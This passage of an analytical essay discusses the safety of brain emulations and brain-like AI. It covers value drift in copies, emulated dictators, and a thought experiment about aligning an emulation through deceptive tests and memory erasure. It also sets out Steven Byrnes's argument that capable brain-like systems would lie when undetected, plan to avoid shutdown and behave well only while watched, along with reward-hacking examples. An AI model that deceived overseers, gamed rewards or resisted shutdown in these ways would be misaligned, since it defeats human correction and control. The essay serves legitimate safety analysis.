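The argument for a slower takeoff is reasonable for the first emulations, which would need so much computing power that people could run only a few, and not very fast. It is weaker if emulation arrives after computers have become cheap, because people could then copy one successful scan into a large population almost at once. Even a takeoff that starts slowly might speed up, since emulated researchers could help design AI that isn't based on the brain and improves much faster.

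People would probably also see a complete human emulation coming, which would give them time to prepare. By the 2026 essay's estimate, scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 specialized microscopes and at least a thousand laboratory workers, a project that would be hard to hide. Researchers would also almost certainly want to emulate a mouse first.

The date is much harder to predict. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation would be possible before the middle of the century if trends in investment and technology continued. Schons now guesses the late 2040s but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer, and he estimates in his Asimov Press essay that a few hundred people are working on the problem. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, once AI systems can do research as well as people, a human emulation might follow in as little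 as six months, though more than a year is more likely. Any warning would also cover only complete emulations, because a program that copies a few useful parts of the brain doesn't need a factory full of microscopes.

The claim about motives matters most for safety. An emulation would start with its original's values only if the copy accurately reproduced the parts of the brain that determine them, and it would keep them only if they survived a life unlike any human's. Even an emulation that kept its original's values could be unsafe, because those values might not be good.

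### Errors in the copy

Scientists disagree on how accurate a copy has to be. Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, warns that people could hurt themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them.

Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, which suggests that the fast signalling between neurons can tolerate large errors. The rules by which neurons change over hours and days seem more sensitive. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. Friends would recognize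 the person but notice changes in mood, learning and personality. Wrong rules might also put the emulation into states that no living brain can enter.

This is good evidence that small chemical changes affect how people feel and learn, but weaker evidence that they affect what people value. Millions of people take antidepressants and still love their children and pay their debts. Brain diseases are more worrying. Frontotemporal dementia, for example, can make a considerate person callous while leaving much of their memory intact. So a few errors in an emulation would probably change its values greatly, while many would hardly affect them, and at present nobody could tell which kind its builders had made.

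The direction of the errors matters too. If an emulation's concern for strangers changes by 0.1% a day, randomly up or down, the changes mostly cancel, and the total change after ten years is typically about 6%. If every change is downwards, 31% of the concern is gone after one year and 97% after ten. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that a model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, but an emulation could meet that standard every day and still drift in one direction.

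Testing whether a copy kept the original's values would be hard. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could compare the copy with the original. Friends could question the copy, but an hour's conversation mostly tests the fast signalling between neurons, and an emulation that couldn't form lasting memories might pass. Experiments on mice could show whether an emulated animal remembers a maze, but they would provide little evidence about whether an emulated person was still honest.

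### A perfect copy in a strange life

A perfect copy would also begin to change as soon as it started running. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of ideas for making advanced AI safe, warns that an emulation may be less moral than its original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

#### Speed and isolation

If an emulation ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would live through a century in about five weeks. Its values could change as much as a person's do in a lifetime before anyone thought to check them.

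The first emulations probably couldn't run at anywhere near a thousand times normal speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips. The program has to update the neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish each step before any can start the next. At $N$ times normal speed, they have $100/N$ microseconds for each step. The calculations take about 11 microseconds. At five times normal speed, the chips have 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for exchanging signals. At ten times, they have only 10 and can't keep up. Better hardware or a simplified model might remove this limit, but the first overseers would probably be watching someone who lives five years for each of theirs.

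Even that would make ordinary friendship difficult. Other people do a lot to keep a person decent by objecting to cruelty and ceasing to trust liars. Someone who lives at a different speed would hear from them less often. The closest human evidence comes from solitary confinement, which leaves many prisoners anxious, depressed or paranoid. But many were ill beforehand, and mental illness is not the same as bad values, so this evidence doesn't show that a lonely emulation would become dangerous. Its builders could give it company by running other emulations at the same speed, if they could afford the chips. One forecast implies that 1% of the world's AI chips in 2027 would be enough for about fifty emulations.

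#### Duplication

The easiest way to give an emulated person company would be to run more copies of them, since nobody would have to scan another brain. The copies would start out identical and then diverge. Mineault and colleagues compare them to identical twins, who have the same genes but can lead very different lives. Copies would be much more alike than twins at first, because they would also share every memory up to the scan. Still, twins show that people who start with the same genes can end up wanting different things.

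Carl Shulman pointed out in 2010 that selection could change the values of a population of emulations even if no individual's values changed. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 emulations don't mind if their employer deletes a copy of them when a job ends. Employers find them convenient and double their number every month, while the number of the others stays the same. After seven months there are 1,280 of the willing emulations and 990 of the others, so most of the population now doesn't mind being deleted. Shulman argued that such pressures could favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought these groups might find it easier to override human values, though their ability to cooperate might also help solve global coordination problems.

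Something similar happens slowly among people when a religious group has more children than its neighbours and becomes a larger share of the population. Copying would be much faster than having children, and the economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1994 that an emulation might keep copying itself until a copy's labour was worth no more than the cost of running it. But at first that limit might allow very few copies. Employers would have little reason to buy an emulation's time at about $40,000 an hour, the 2026 essay's estimate, when a senior professional costs about $200.

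#### Unchecked power

Human rulers need other people to obey them, just as the board of a chemical company would need its employees' cooperation to poison a continent. Those people can refuse. An emulated dictator with enough computers could fill his police force and civil service with copies of himself, and would then be free of this restraint.

Many rulers have become more brutal the longer they stayed in office. It's hard to know how much of this was due to power itself, because people who seize control of a country are not typical to begin with, and some leaders have given up power voluntarily. But every ruler has needed human help, so history may understate what power would do to an emulation that didn't need any.

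In 2013, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg thought that the danger of brain emulation depended largely on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, an emulation that wants more copies of itself has to pay for them, and the technology looks comparatively safe. If processing power is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries. They also argued that emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. More tentatively, they thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start.

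### Capable emulations that are not quite human

The owner of an emulation could edit it, and so could the emulation itself. A kind person would not choose to become cruel, for the same reason that Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. But she might change her values by accident while trying to change something else. Doctors treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate dopamine, and some patients become compulsive gamblers. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. Small edits might also add up to a large change in values, because earlier edits would already have changed the person judging each new one.

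Some changes to an emulation's character would be profitable. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarizes a workshop held that March by the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on emulation. Its founder, Randal Koene, interviewed Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and organizations that study the risks of AI. Tallinn worried about an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought an advantage. An employer might well pay more for a worker who never gets bored, and boredom is one of the values whose loss Yudkowsky thought could ruin the future.

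Emulations like this could also appear before anyone builds a complete one. Some AI safety researchers therefore argue that emulation research is harmful by default, even though they would welcome a faithful emulation of a good person.

1. A complete emulation needs accurate models of many things, including cell types, connections, chemical signals and the ways in which neurons change. Some are much harder to study than others, so researchers will succeed with the easier ones years before the rest.
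2. During those years they will be able to make partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of the capacities that make brains powerful but not a whole person.
3. Where researchers can't measure a mechanism, they will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, by training a network until the whole program performs well. Many mechanisms would make the program useful, and few of them would make it behave as the original person would, so training will usually find one that is useful and not human.
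4. The result might act like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, as its inhuman way of learning took it further from what the person would have become.
5. Companies that want powerful AI have no need for the human parts. They could take whatever works, train it further and end up with a more capable system that has nobody's values.

On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Secrecy would help only if a large organization could keep its methods from leaking for many years. Leaving out the slow changes in neurons would make the work safer but remove most of its value, because an emulation that can't learn is little more useful than a language model. Proponents cite a company called Flourish, which they say has about $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

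The first four steps are fairly convincing. Researchers already use training to fill gaps, as Tuthill's group did deliberately when they made a worm's nervous system walk on a fly's legs. The fifth step is less certain, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. Supporters of the argument accept this and attribute it to how little anyone yet understands about the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

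Koene raised the same fear at the workshop, that research into emulation might reveal the insight needed for a sudden leap in AI. Wiley reports that Koene and Sandberg concluded it wouldn't necessarily, because emulation depends more on reproducing neurons than on understanding their algorithms. This answer is reasonable for a project that only copies, but less reassuring for one that has to work out how neurons learn, since a good model of a small piece of cortex would help anyone trying to build a larger one.

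Another objection is that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research. The reply is that people want emulations because they expect them to have abilities that AI systems lack, and a partial emulation could give AI companies some of those abilities first. That seems right, but if AI systems overtake the brain before anyone can copy it, partial emulations will add little danger and complete ones will offer little protection.

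#### Mapping the wiring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that a project aimed at complete human emulations would probably do more harm than good. But he argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring is an exception, and he has since defended that view against the argument above.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One is mainly the cortex, which he thinks runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm. The other contains the innate drives, and he describes it as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons with different jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. A company that wants more capable AI would be interested in the cortex, but Byrnes thinks it would learn little from a complete wiring map, because neuroscientists have already studied small samples of cortex in great detail and a map is a snapshot that doesn't show how the wiring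 changes. Researchers who want to know why people are kind need to understand the drives. He estimates that they work out about ten of those groups of neurons a year, so a few thousand would take centuries. A wiring map would show them where to look first.

Critics answer that a map of the whole brain would include the cortex even if safety research didn't need it. They also say that past attempts to gain a lot of safety in exchange for a little AI progress have mostly gone badly, and that funders can't reliably tell which projects will be exceptions. Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all unread. His case for wiring maps is more specific than the general argument against emulation research, and it could be tested. For instance, if engineers learned nothing useful from complete maps of the mouse cortex, that would count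 in his favour.

### Whose brain comes first

An accurate copy of a cruel person is worse than an inaccurate one. At the 2019 workshop, Koene asked whether a solitary bad actor, once emulated, might become all-powerful. This would be ordinary human malice, but harder to deter than usual. The malicious manager who poisoned the river would already accept a large penalty to hurt the villagers, and if he had a hundred copies, punishing one might not matter much to the others.

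The first people to have their brains scanned for emulation are unlikely to be chosen for their kindness. Because scanning destroys the brain, early volunteers will probably be terminally ill, already dead and preserved, or enthusiastic enough about emulation to accept the risk. Whoever pays for the scan, which could cost billions of dollars, may also want a say in whose brain is used.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Eth (2017) thinks whole brain emulation is likely to be the best route to safe advanced AI, especially if researchers emulate particularly moral people. Mineault and colleagues are more doubtful. Using Gandhi as an example, they point out that even choosing an exemplary person raises difficult questions about identity and values. They also quote Descartes, who thought the greatest minds are capable of great vices as well as great virtues.

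It is hard in practice to tell how a candidate would use a great deal of power, because her good record comes from a life in which other people could stop her from doing wrong, and nobody can give her that power just to find out.

Emulating several people would be safer than emulating one if the others could restrain anyone who abused power. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would abuse great power and no test can identify which. Emulating one person then carries a 1% chance of giving that power to someone who would abuse it, with nobody comparable to oppose him. Emulating fifty people carries about a 40% chance of including at least one such person, but he would almost certainly be heavily outnumbered. If a single attacker can overpower everyone else, however, emulating fifty is much more dangerous than emulating one. Whether an attacker could do so depends on Eckersley and Sandberg's question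 of whether computers can be made secure.

Developers might try to avoid choosing one person to copy by averaging many brains. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a company in 2080 scans thousands of volunteers and averages their brains into one emulation, called Emma. The company picks volunteers for how well they function, not for how moral they are. Emma is barely coherent at first, because an average of many minds is not a working mind. She needs the equivalent of several million years of trial and error before she can think clearly. By then she is not a copy of anyone, and the company has to find out what her values are and correct them.

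### Keeping an emulation safe without mistreating it

Emma's story is mainly about that correction. The company secretly puts her in simulated situations where her wishes conflict with the interests of humanity. Sometimes it makes her believe she has escaped into the real world, and gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself, change her goals or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They link forbidden thoughts to fear and anxiety until she stops having them. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and give her an aversion to thinking about her values. When she goes on sale, the company prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

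Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that aligning an emulation (making its goals match human values) could easily involve treating it in ways that would be grossly wrong if done to a person. They set out ten challenges that developers would have to meet, based on wrongs such as deceiving an emulation, brainwashing it, making it suffer and destroying it. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, or that a typical emulation would suffer everything Emma does. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should delay until these problems are solved.

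The treatment could be defended as necessary to prevent a catastrophe for everyone, since societies accept some wrongs to prevent much greater ones. This defense depends on the treatment making emulations safe, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

If engineers edit an emulation until it passes every test, its values come from the editing and no longer from the person whose brain they copied. Like the developers of any other AI system, the engineers can then see that the emulation behaves well in training but not why. The more they edit it, the less they can rely on it being easy for people to understand.

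The treatment could also create a danger that most AI systems may not pose. An emulation would have the brain circuits that make people vengeful, which Deep Blue lacked, so the story of the resentful machine could apply to it. If Emma discovered what the company had done to earlier versions of her, she might want revenge for the same reasons a person would, and a copy that began without malice could develop it. Erasing her memories might prevent this, but only as long as none of her copies found out.

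Developers who wanted to treat emulations well would have to give up some of their tests. They could tell an emulation that tests will happen without saying when, as employers do with security staff, and they could ask for consent before scanning the original. Consent would be only a partial safeguard, because the person who agreed might not be the one who suffered, and a copy made from thousands of people has no single original to ask. These limits on testing would protect the emulation, but its overseers would know less about how it would behave with real power. They would then have to rely more on restricting what it could do, which few people would accept for themselves either.

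## Brain-like systems without human social drives

A brain emulation would inherit the innate drives of the person it copies, both kind and spiteful, but the builders of brain-like AI have to choose the drives themselves. Steven Byrnes defends brain mapping because it might explain the human drives. He expects that if builders copied the brain's ability to learn but left out its social drives, the resulting AI could run a company for years and would not care whether its customers or programmers lived or died.

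### Learning and steering

Byrnes sets out his model of the brain in *Two Subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that he revised in January 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, belongs to what he calls the Learning Subsystem. Its outputs start out random, which might make a baby twitch, and become useful only through learning. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which holds rules that evolved and are encoded in the genome. Some of these rules produce a reaction directly, such as goosebumps in the cold. Others, the innate drives, send the Learning Subsystem a reward or penalty for what has just happened.

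Similar brains learn different things because their drives differ. A squirrel's cortex probably learns in much the same way as a person's, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's rewards gaining other people's respect. Programmers can similarly use the same learning algorithm to master chess or Go by changing the reward.

A rule in the genome can't refer to a colleague or a joke, because the Learning Subsystem acquires those concepts during life, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will store them. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect these concepts to the genome's rules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay about his work, uses laughter as an example.

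1. A baby has an innate circuit that produces laughter when it detects slight danger in a safe setting, as in tickling. (Researchers have found such circuits in rats.)
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and tries to predict when the baby will laugh.
3. Neurons that help the prediction keep their connections to the assessor, and the other connections weaken.
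4. Years later, an awkward remark in a meeting activates neurons that the assessor associates with harmless danger. The adult laughs, although the innate circuit has no concept of a meeting.

Shame and sympathy would develop in much the same way, but with a penalty or a reward in place of the laugh.

Some neuroscience supports this model. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if evolution put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex fairly uniform. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic neurons that make an isolated mouse seek company. But the Asterisk essay, though sympathetic to the theory, calls it far from validated in its details and says that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

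Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides think that evolution built specialized abilities into the cortex. Byrnes names them among his opponents in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. If they are right, some of what makes people decent may be in the cortex. But an AI would not inherit these built-in abilities if engineers copied only the cortex's learning algorithm and started it from random settings.

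### What the builders would leave out

Byrnes thinks a brain-like system probably needs a few innate drives to work at all. Without curiosity, it might never explore. Without a built-in pull towards human speech and activity, it might spend its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. But he doesn't think intelligence requires compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. Since nobody knows how the brain produces these, he expects developers to put off building them.

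The developers will still have to reward something, and they can write any reward. One of Byrnes's examples is a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account. This would be easy to program and would work well at first, but it would fail once the system was capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank's website instead of earning it.

Jeff Hawkins, who also tries to reverse-engineer the cortex, divides the brain in much the same way but draws the opposite conclusion. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a copied cortex would be safe because a cortex alone has no goals, any more than a map does. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone has no goals. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. But nobody plans to build only a cortex, because a useful machine needs drives, and its safety depends on which ones people give it.

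### Two explanations of competence

In February 2026 Byrnes turned this into a more general argument, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, and is indifferent to who dies. He wrote the argument as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who points out that almost no mind anyone has met, human or artificial, is like this.

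Byrnes agrees that it would be strange to expect an object picked at random, such as a clod of earth, to be a sociopath. But an AI system that can found a company and run it for years is not a random object. If running the company takes 50 important decisions, and only one option in ten keeps it in business each time, a system choosing at random would succeed once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so something must explain how a successful system finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

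One is what he calls *consequentialism*, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work like this, and he thinks the brain does too. The other is imitation, in which the system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. He believes that today's language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

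A harmless goal tends to become dangerous when a system searches for any way to achieve it. If the system gets a reward whenever a person is happy, the surest way to get it may be to drug her. A penalty for lying can become a penalty for getting caught. The system would then lie whenever it expected to get away with it, like the indifferent agent that goes back to doing harm when detection is unlikely.

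Developers already try to correct such behaviour by training an agent, watching it, switching it off if it does something they dislike, and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this method to keep producing impressive results for quite a while. But a system that is good at planning will eventually plan to avoid being shut down, as the coffee-fetching robot does. It will behave well while anyone is watching, so the developers will think they have fixed the problem.

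#### Going beyond human data

Imitation would avoid this problem, but Byrnes thinks it can't lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without outside training data, but Byrnes thinks language models like those of early 2026 could not. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. A method that worked for centuries would have to test ideas by their results, which would reintroduce consequentialism. So either language models remain imitators and some other design reaches superintelligence, or someone changes them until they are no longer mainly imitators. He expects ruthlessness in both cases, unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

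A commenter on the essay raised two good objections. The first was that developers were already using more and more reinforcement learning to train language models, so it was risky to assume that nearly all the models' abilities came from imitation. The second was that a system that began by imitating people might keep roughly human goals while it learned to search for outcomes. Humans search for outcomes too, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, and an AI system might be able to imitate that whole process, including the instincts.

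Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to learn an unfamiliar subject the same way. He also expects whatever a model absorbed from people to become diluted as it keeps learning from results. This dilution is plausible for models sealed in a box for centuries, but much less convincing for a system that works for a few weeks before its developers inspect and retrain it.

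Humans also show that an agent can look for the best way to get what it wants without being ruthless, if something else in it opposes ruthlessness. Byrnes accepts this, and says that evolution gave people drives that specifically counter it. His argument therefore depends on developers failing to do the same for AI. Someone could accept every other step and still be fairly optimistic if she thought developers would take the problem seriously and had enough time to solve it. Byrnes thinks they have neither the inclination nor a method, and considers even a 50% chance of surviving continued AI development much too optimistic.

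### Four social rewards

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers which human drives would be worth copying. He describes four that he thinks explain much of how people treat one another. They depend on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| The other person is | Reward depends on how they feel in general | Reward depends on how they feel about oneself |
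|---|---|---|
| A friend | **Sympathy:** it is pleasant when they are happy and unpleasant when they suffer | **Approval:** it is pleasant when they like or admire one |
| An enemy | **Schadenfreude:** it is pleasant when they suffer and unpleasant when they are happy | **Provocation:** it is pleasant to anger them, which leads to picking fights |

Each reward in the bottom row is the one above it with the sign reversed. Byrnes would leave both bottom-row rewards out of an AI system by permanently fixing the setting that marks someone as friend or enemy to "friend". He thinks the system could still stand up to people. For example, it could stop a bully out of sympathy for the victims, without wanting the bully to suffer.

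In this model, hostility and sympathy are separate drives that developers would have to build in, and they have no obvious reason to build in hostility. A system with neither drive is indifferent to people, which means it gives their welfare zero weight in Levine's formula. If a brain-like AI did terrible harm, it would therefore most likely do so as a means to some other goal or as a side effect. It might threaten people or punish them for breaking agreements, because a reputation for revenge is useful, but it would stop once revenge no longer served its goals.

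Some biological evidence supports treating hostility and kindness as separable. Researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells in rodents that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes suspects that the friendly and hostile rewards in people also depend on different groups of cells, though the rodent results are only weak evidence for anything as specific as enjoying an enemy's misfortune.

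He also has a reservation about leaving hostility out, because he thinks people sympathize partly by briefly simulating what another person feels, and a system that lacked a major human emotion might be bad at this. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Adding sympathy is also risky, because an AI system that tracked human happiness well could become malicious if someone reversed the sign of its reward by mistake, as happened with GPT-2. A system that took no interest in people's feelings would have no such reward to reverse.

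### Doubts about copying the friendly drives

Byrnes doesn't think adding sympathy and a wish for approval would be enough to make a brain-like system safe. Sympathy alone would produce another kind of ruthless optimizer, one that aimed to make people feel good and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. In people, the wish for approval counteracts this because it develops into pride in being honest and respecting what others want, which can influence someone even when she is alone. A system would need both drives, and Byrnes's notes discuss several ways the combination could still fail.

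#### Who counts

Human sympathy seems to start from innate detectors for things like faces and voices. It reliably extends to family members and not to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI system whose sympathy didn't extend to people would care about them as little as people care about bacteria. A system that sympathized with teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed. Programmers can already build good detectors for human faces and speech, but these would only determine where the system's sympathy starts. People can learn to care about bees from an essay, and they can also shut out someone's suffering because it is unpleasant to think about. A system that kept learning could likewise extend its sympathy or narrow it.

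#### Honesty without the risk of getting caught

When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If honesty depends on such thoughts, it could disappear in a system so capable that it could no longer imagine getting caught. The effects of power and isolation on people also suggest that good behaviour needs occasional contact with others who can object.

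On the other hand, Byrnes notices that he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them, and that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind. He therefore seems to be motivated more by pride in being honest than by fear of getting caught. People can also want to deserve the approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. He concludes that some good motives can survive a huge difference in power, but only if they develop in the right way. An approval drive could easily teach a system to *seem* honest, because people's reactions depend directly on how it comes across.

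#### Outcomes against virtues

Suppose a system wants everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow society's norms. It might gradually change the norms, without ever breaking one, until they allowed putting everyone on heroin drips. Byrnes once worried that the desire for an outcome would always eventually override the desire to follow norms. He now thinks a system with foresight could notice where its conduct was leading and disapprove, since people can care about both honesty and the future.

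He also argues that there must be some strength of sympathy that matters without taking over, because extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect. He admits that nobody knows what that strength is. The argument doesn't show that the safe range is wide enough to hit, or that a system would stay in it as it learned.

Byrnes's preferred plan is to build a system that enjoys resolving its own confusion and takes pride in telling people what it has worked out, even if they don't want to hear it. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and would explain the options. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

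### Whether intelligence needs social drives

The danger Byrnes describes would mostly disappear if a system needed human-like social drives to become intelligent, because a system built without them wouldn't work very well. Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly argued in 2017 that comparisons with people, though misleading for most AI designs, are appropriate and even crucial for AI that imitates the essential computations of human thought. They suggested that such a system may not develop its abilities without basic drives that promote social interaction, and that these drives could give designers a starting point for making it friendly.

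Their disagreement with Byrnes has little to do with the cortex, since O'Reilly also thinks that it learns from scratch. Byrnes even accepts that a young AI system may need an innate interest in people and language, but being interested in people is much less than caring about them. A con artist, for example, needs to be extremely interested in what other people think and feel. A system with a drive to pay attention to people could learn a great deal from their company without having any drive to be kind.

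One of the four co-authors later became more pessimistic. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he wrote that he still endorsed much of the paper's logic but not its optimistic conclusions, which he had only half accepted at the time as a compromise. One reason, he wrote in a comment below the post, is that human prosocial instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a brain-like system probably won't have them. The other is that even people with those instincts are "not well-aligned" outside the particular societies that keep them in check. He thinks genocide and slavery came from a mixture of psychopathy, false beliefs and self-interest, with many ordinary people going along because their families would suffer if they refused.

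He still uses the comparison with people to explain the risk. Most people know that a clever, determined person can be deceptive and dangerous, so someone who pictures an AI system as a person without the usual instincts may understand the danger better than someone who pictures it as a tool.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that any generally intelligent agent needs drives of its own, including curiosity and self-preservation, and that the independence that makes it useful also enables it to deceive and disobey. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and that developers can at best achieve what he calls *bounded alignment*, in which almost everyone affected by an agent finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time. He thinks this would be easier to achieve with more animal-like agents, because people and agents would understand one another better.

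This is a reasonable standard for a dog or a colleague, but Minai expects millions or billions of agents. If a million of them each made 100 decisions a day and behaved acceptably in 99.99% of them, they would still commit 10,000 unacceptable acts a day. Most might be trivial, but people tolerate each other's lapses partly because one person can do only limited damage. Making agents more animal-like could also give them unwanted motives. Minai lists dominance-seeking, a common reason people hurt one another, among the drives that grow out of self-preservation.

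Minai also recommends teaching values in stages from the beginning, as parents do. He compares the usual practice of training a powerful model first and correcting it afterwards to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. Byrnes doubts that a good upbringing would last. He argues that children often behave as their parents wish until they move to a distant city, where they settle into whatever suits them, and that a system that keeps learning would do the same. Its innate drives and the world would determine what suits it, so he works mostly on designing the reward. The two proposals are compatible, but if Byrnes is right, even the best teaching can't make up for missing innate drives.

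### Human psychopathy as evidence

Psychopaths are the nearest human equivalent of the system Byrnes describes. He has known a couple of high-functioning psychopaths well. They understood science, other people and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about honour and justice correctly, but this knowledge didn't motivate them. If he describes them accurately, intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts, and understanding morality doesn't guarantee acting on it.

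Evidence from crime suggests that weak concern for others leads people to do harm as a means to an end more than out of passion. In a 2002 study of 125 people imprisoned for homicide in Canada, Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter classified more than 90% of the killings by psychopathic offenders as primarily instrumental, such as killing for money, compared with about half of those by other offenders. This fits Byrnes's view that indifference is different from hostility, but instrumental killers can also enjoy killing, and the sample excludes killers who were never caught.

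A more basic limit of the comparison is that psychopaths do have social drives. Byrnes himself observes that they find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys, and many enjoy status or dominance. Some enjoy cruelty for its own sake. They are also often impulsive, which probably makes them easier to catch, and an AI system might not share that trait. So psychopathy supports the claim that a mind can be intelligent and callous, but it can't show how a mind with no social drives would behave.

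Human sociopaths and psychopaths aren't very good evidence about catastrophe either. The post by the co-author of the 2017 paper puts their share of the population at 5–10% without giving a source, while studies using the standard clinical checklist usually find about 1%. Even the lower figure means tens of millions of people worldwide. Most of them don't kill anyone, and societies survive them. But they age, can go to prison and need other people's cooperation, and an AI system might escape most of these restraints.

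### Living neurons on a chip

Using living human neurons is unlikely to avoid the problem, even though the builders wouldn't have to work out how to imitate them. An experiment called DishBrain, reported in 2022 by Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, shows why. They grew about 800,000 neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. They then connected the cultures to a simplified version of Pong, with one paddle and no opponent.

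1. Electrodes stimulated one area of the culture to represent the position of the ball.
2. The program read the activity in other areas and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a short, regular burst of stimulation.
4. If it missed, the culture received several seconds of irregular stimulation, and the game restarted.

The experiment tested a theory that neurons change their activity to make their inputs more predictable. If so, the neurons should learn to hit the ball to avoid the irregular signals. Within about five minutes, the cultures sustained longer rallies, though they still missed often. Cultures that got no feedback did not improve. Human cells did slightly better than mouse cells. The researchers called the result a form of sentience, meaning that the cells responded adaptively to sensory signals. Other neuroscientists objected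 strongly to the word.

In Byrnes's terms, the cells did the learning and the researchers did the steering. The neurons had no built-in drive to play Pong. The researchers followed each hit with regular stimulation and each miss with irregular stimulation, and if they had swapped the two, the same culture would presumably have learned to avoid the ball. The cells may have contributed a tendency to favor predictable inputs, but mouse and human cells both had it, and it has no obvious connection with kindness.

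Later work has made such tissue more useful without giving it values. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University connected a computer to a brain organoid, a small ball of tissue grown from human stem cells, and used the combined system to identify which of eight people was pronouncing a Japanese vowel, with about 78% accuracy. The organoid transformed the signals, and ordinary software learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's activity. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a device that contains living human neurons, and customers choose what the neurons learn to do by programming their own tasks.

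Larger cultures of the same kind would have more capacity to learn, but they would still lack social drives and an upbringing. Biologists can grow hypothalamic neurons from stem cells, so a future culture might contain some working drives. Its builders could not assume these drives would be friendly, because a hypothalamus contains circuits for aggression as well as care.

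## Language models: learning decency and hostility from human text

A culture of human neurons on a chip contains nothing that people have thought or written, whereas a language model learned from an enormous amount of human text. The model has no human cells, hormones or innate drives, but the people who wrote that text had all of them. The text includes both letters of condolence and death threats, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue either.

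### From predicting text to playing a character

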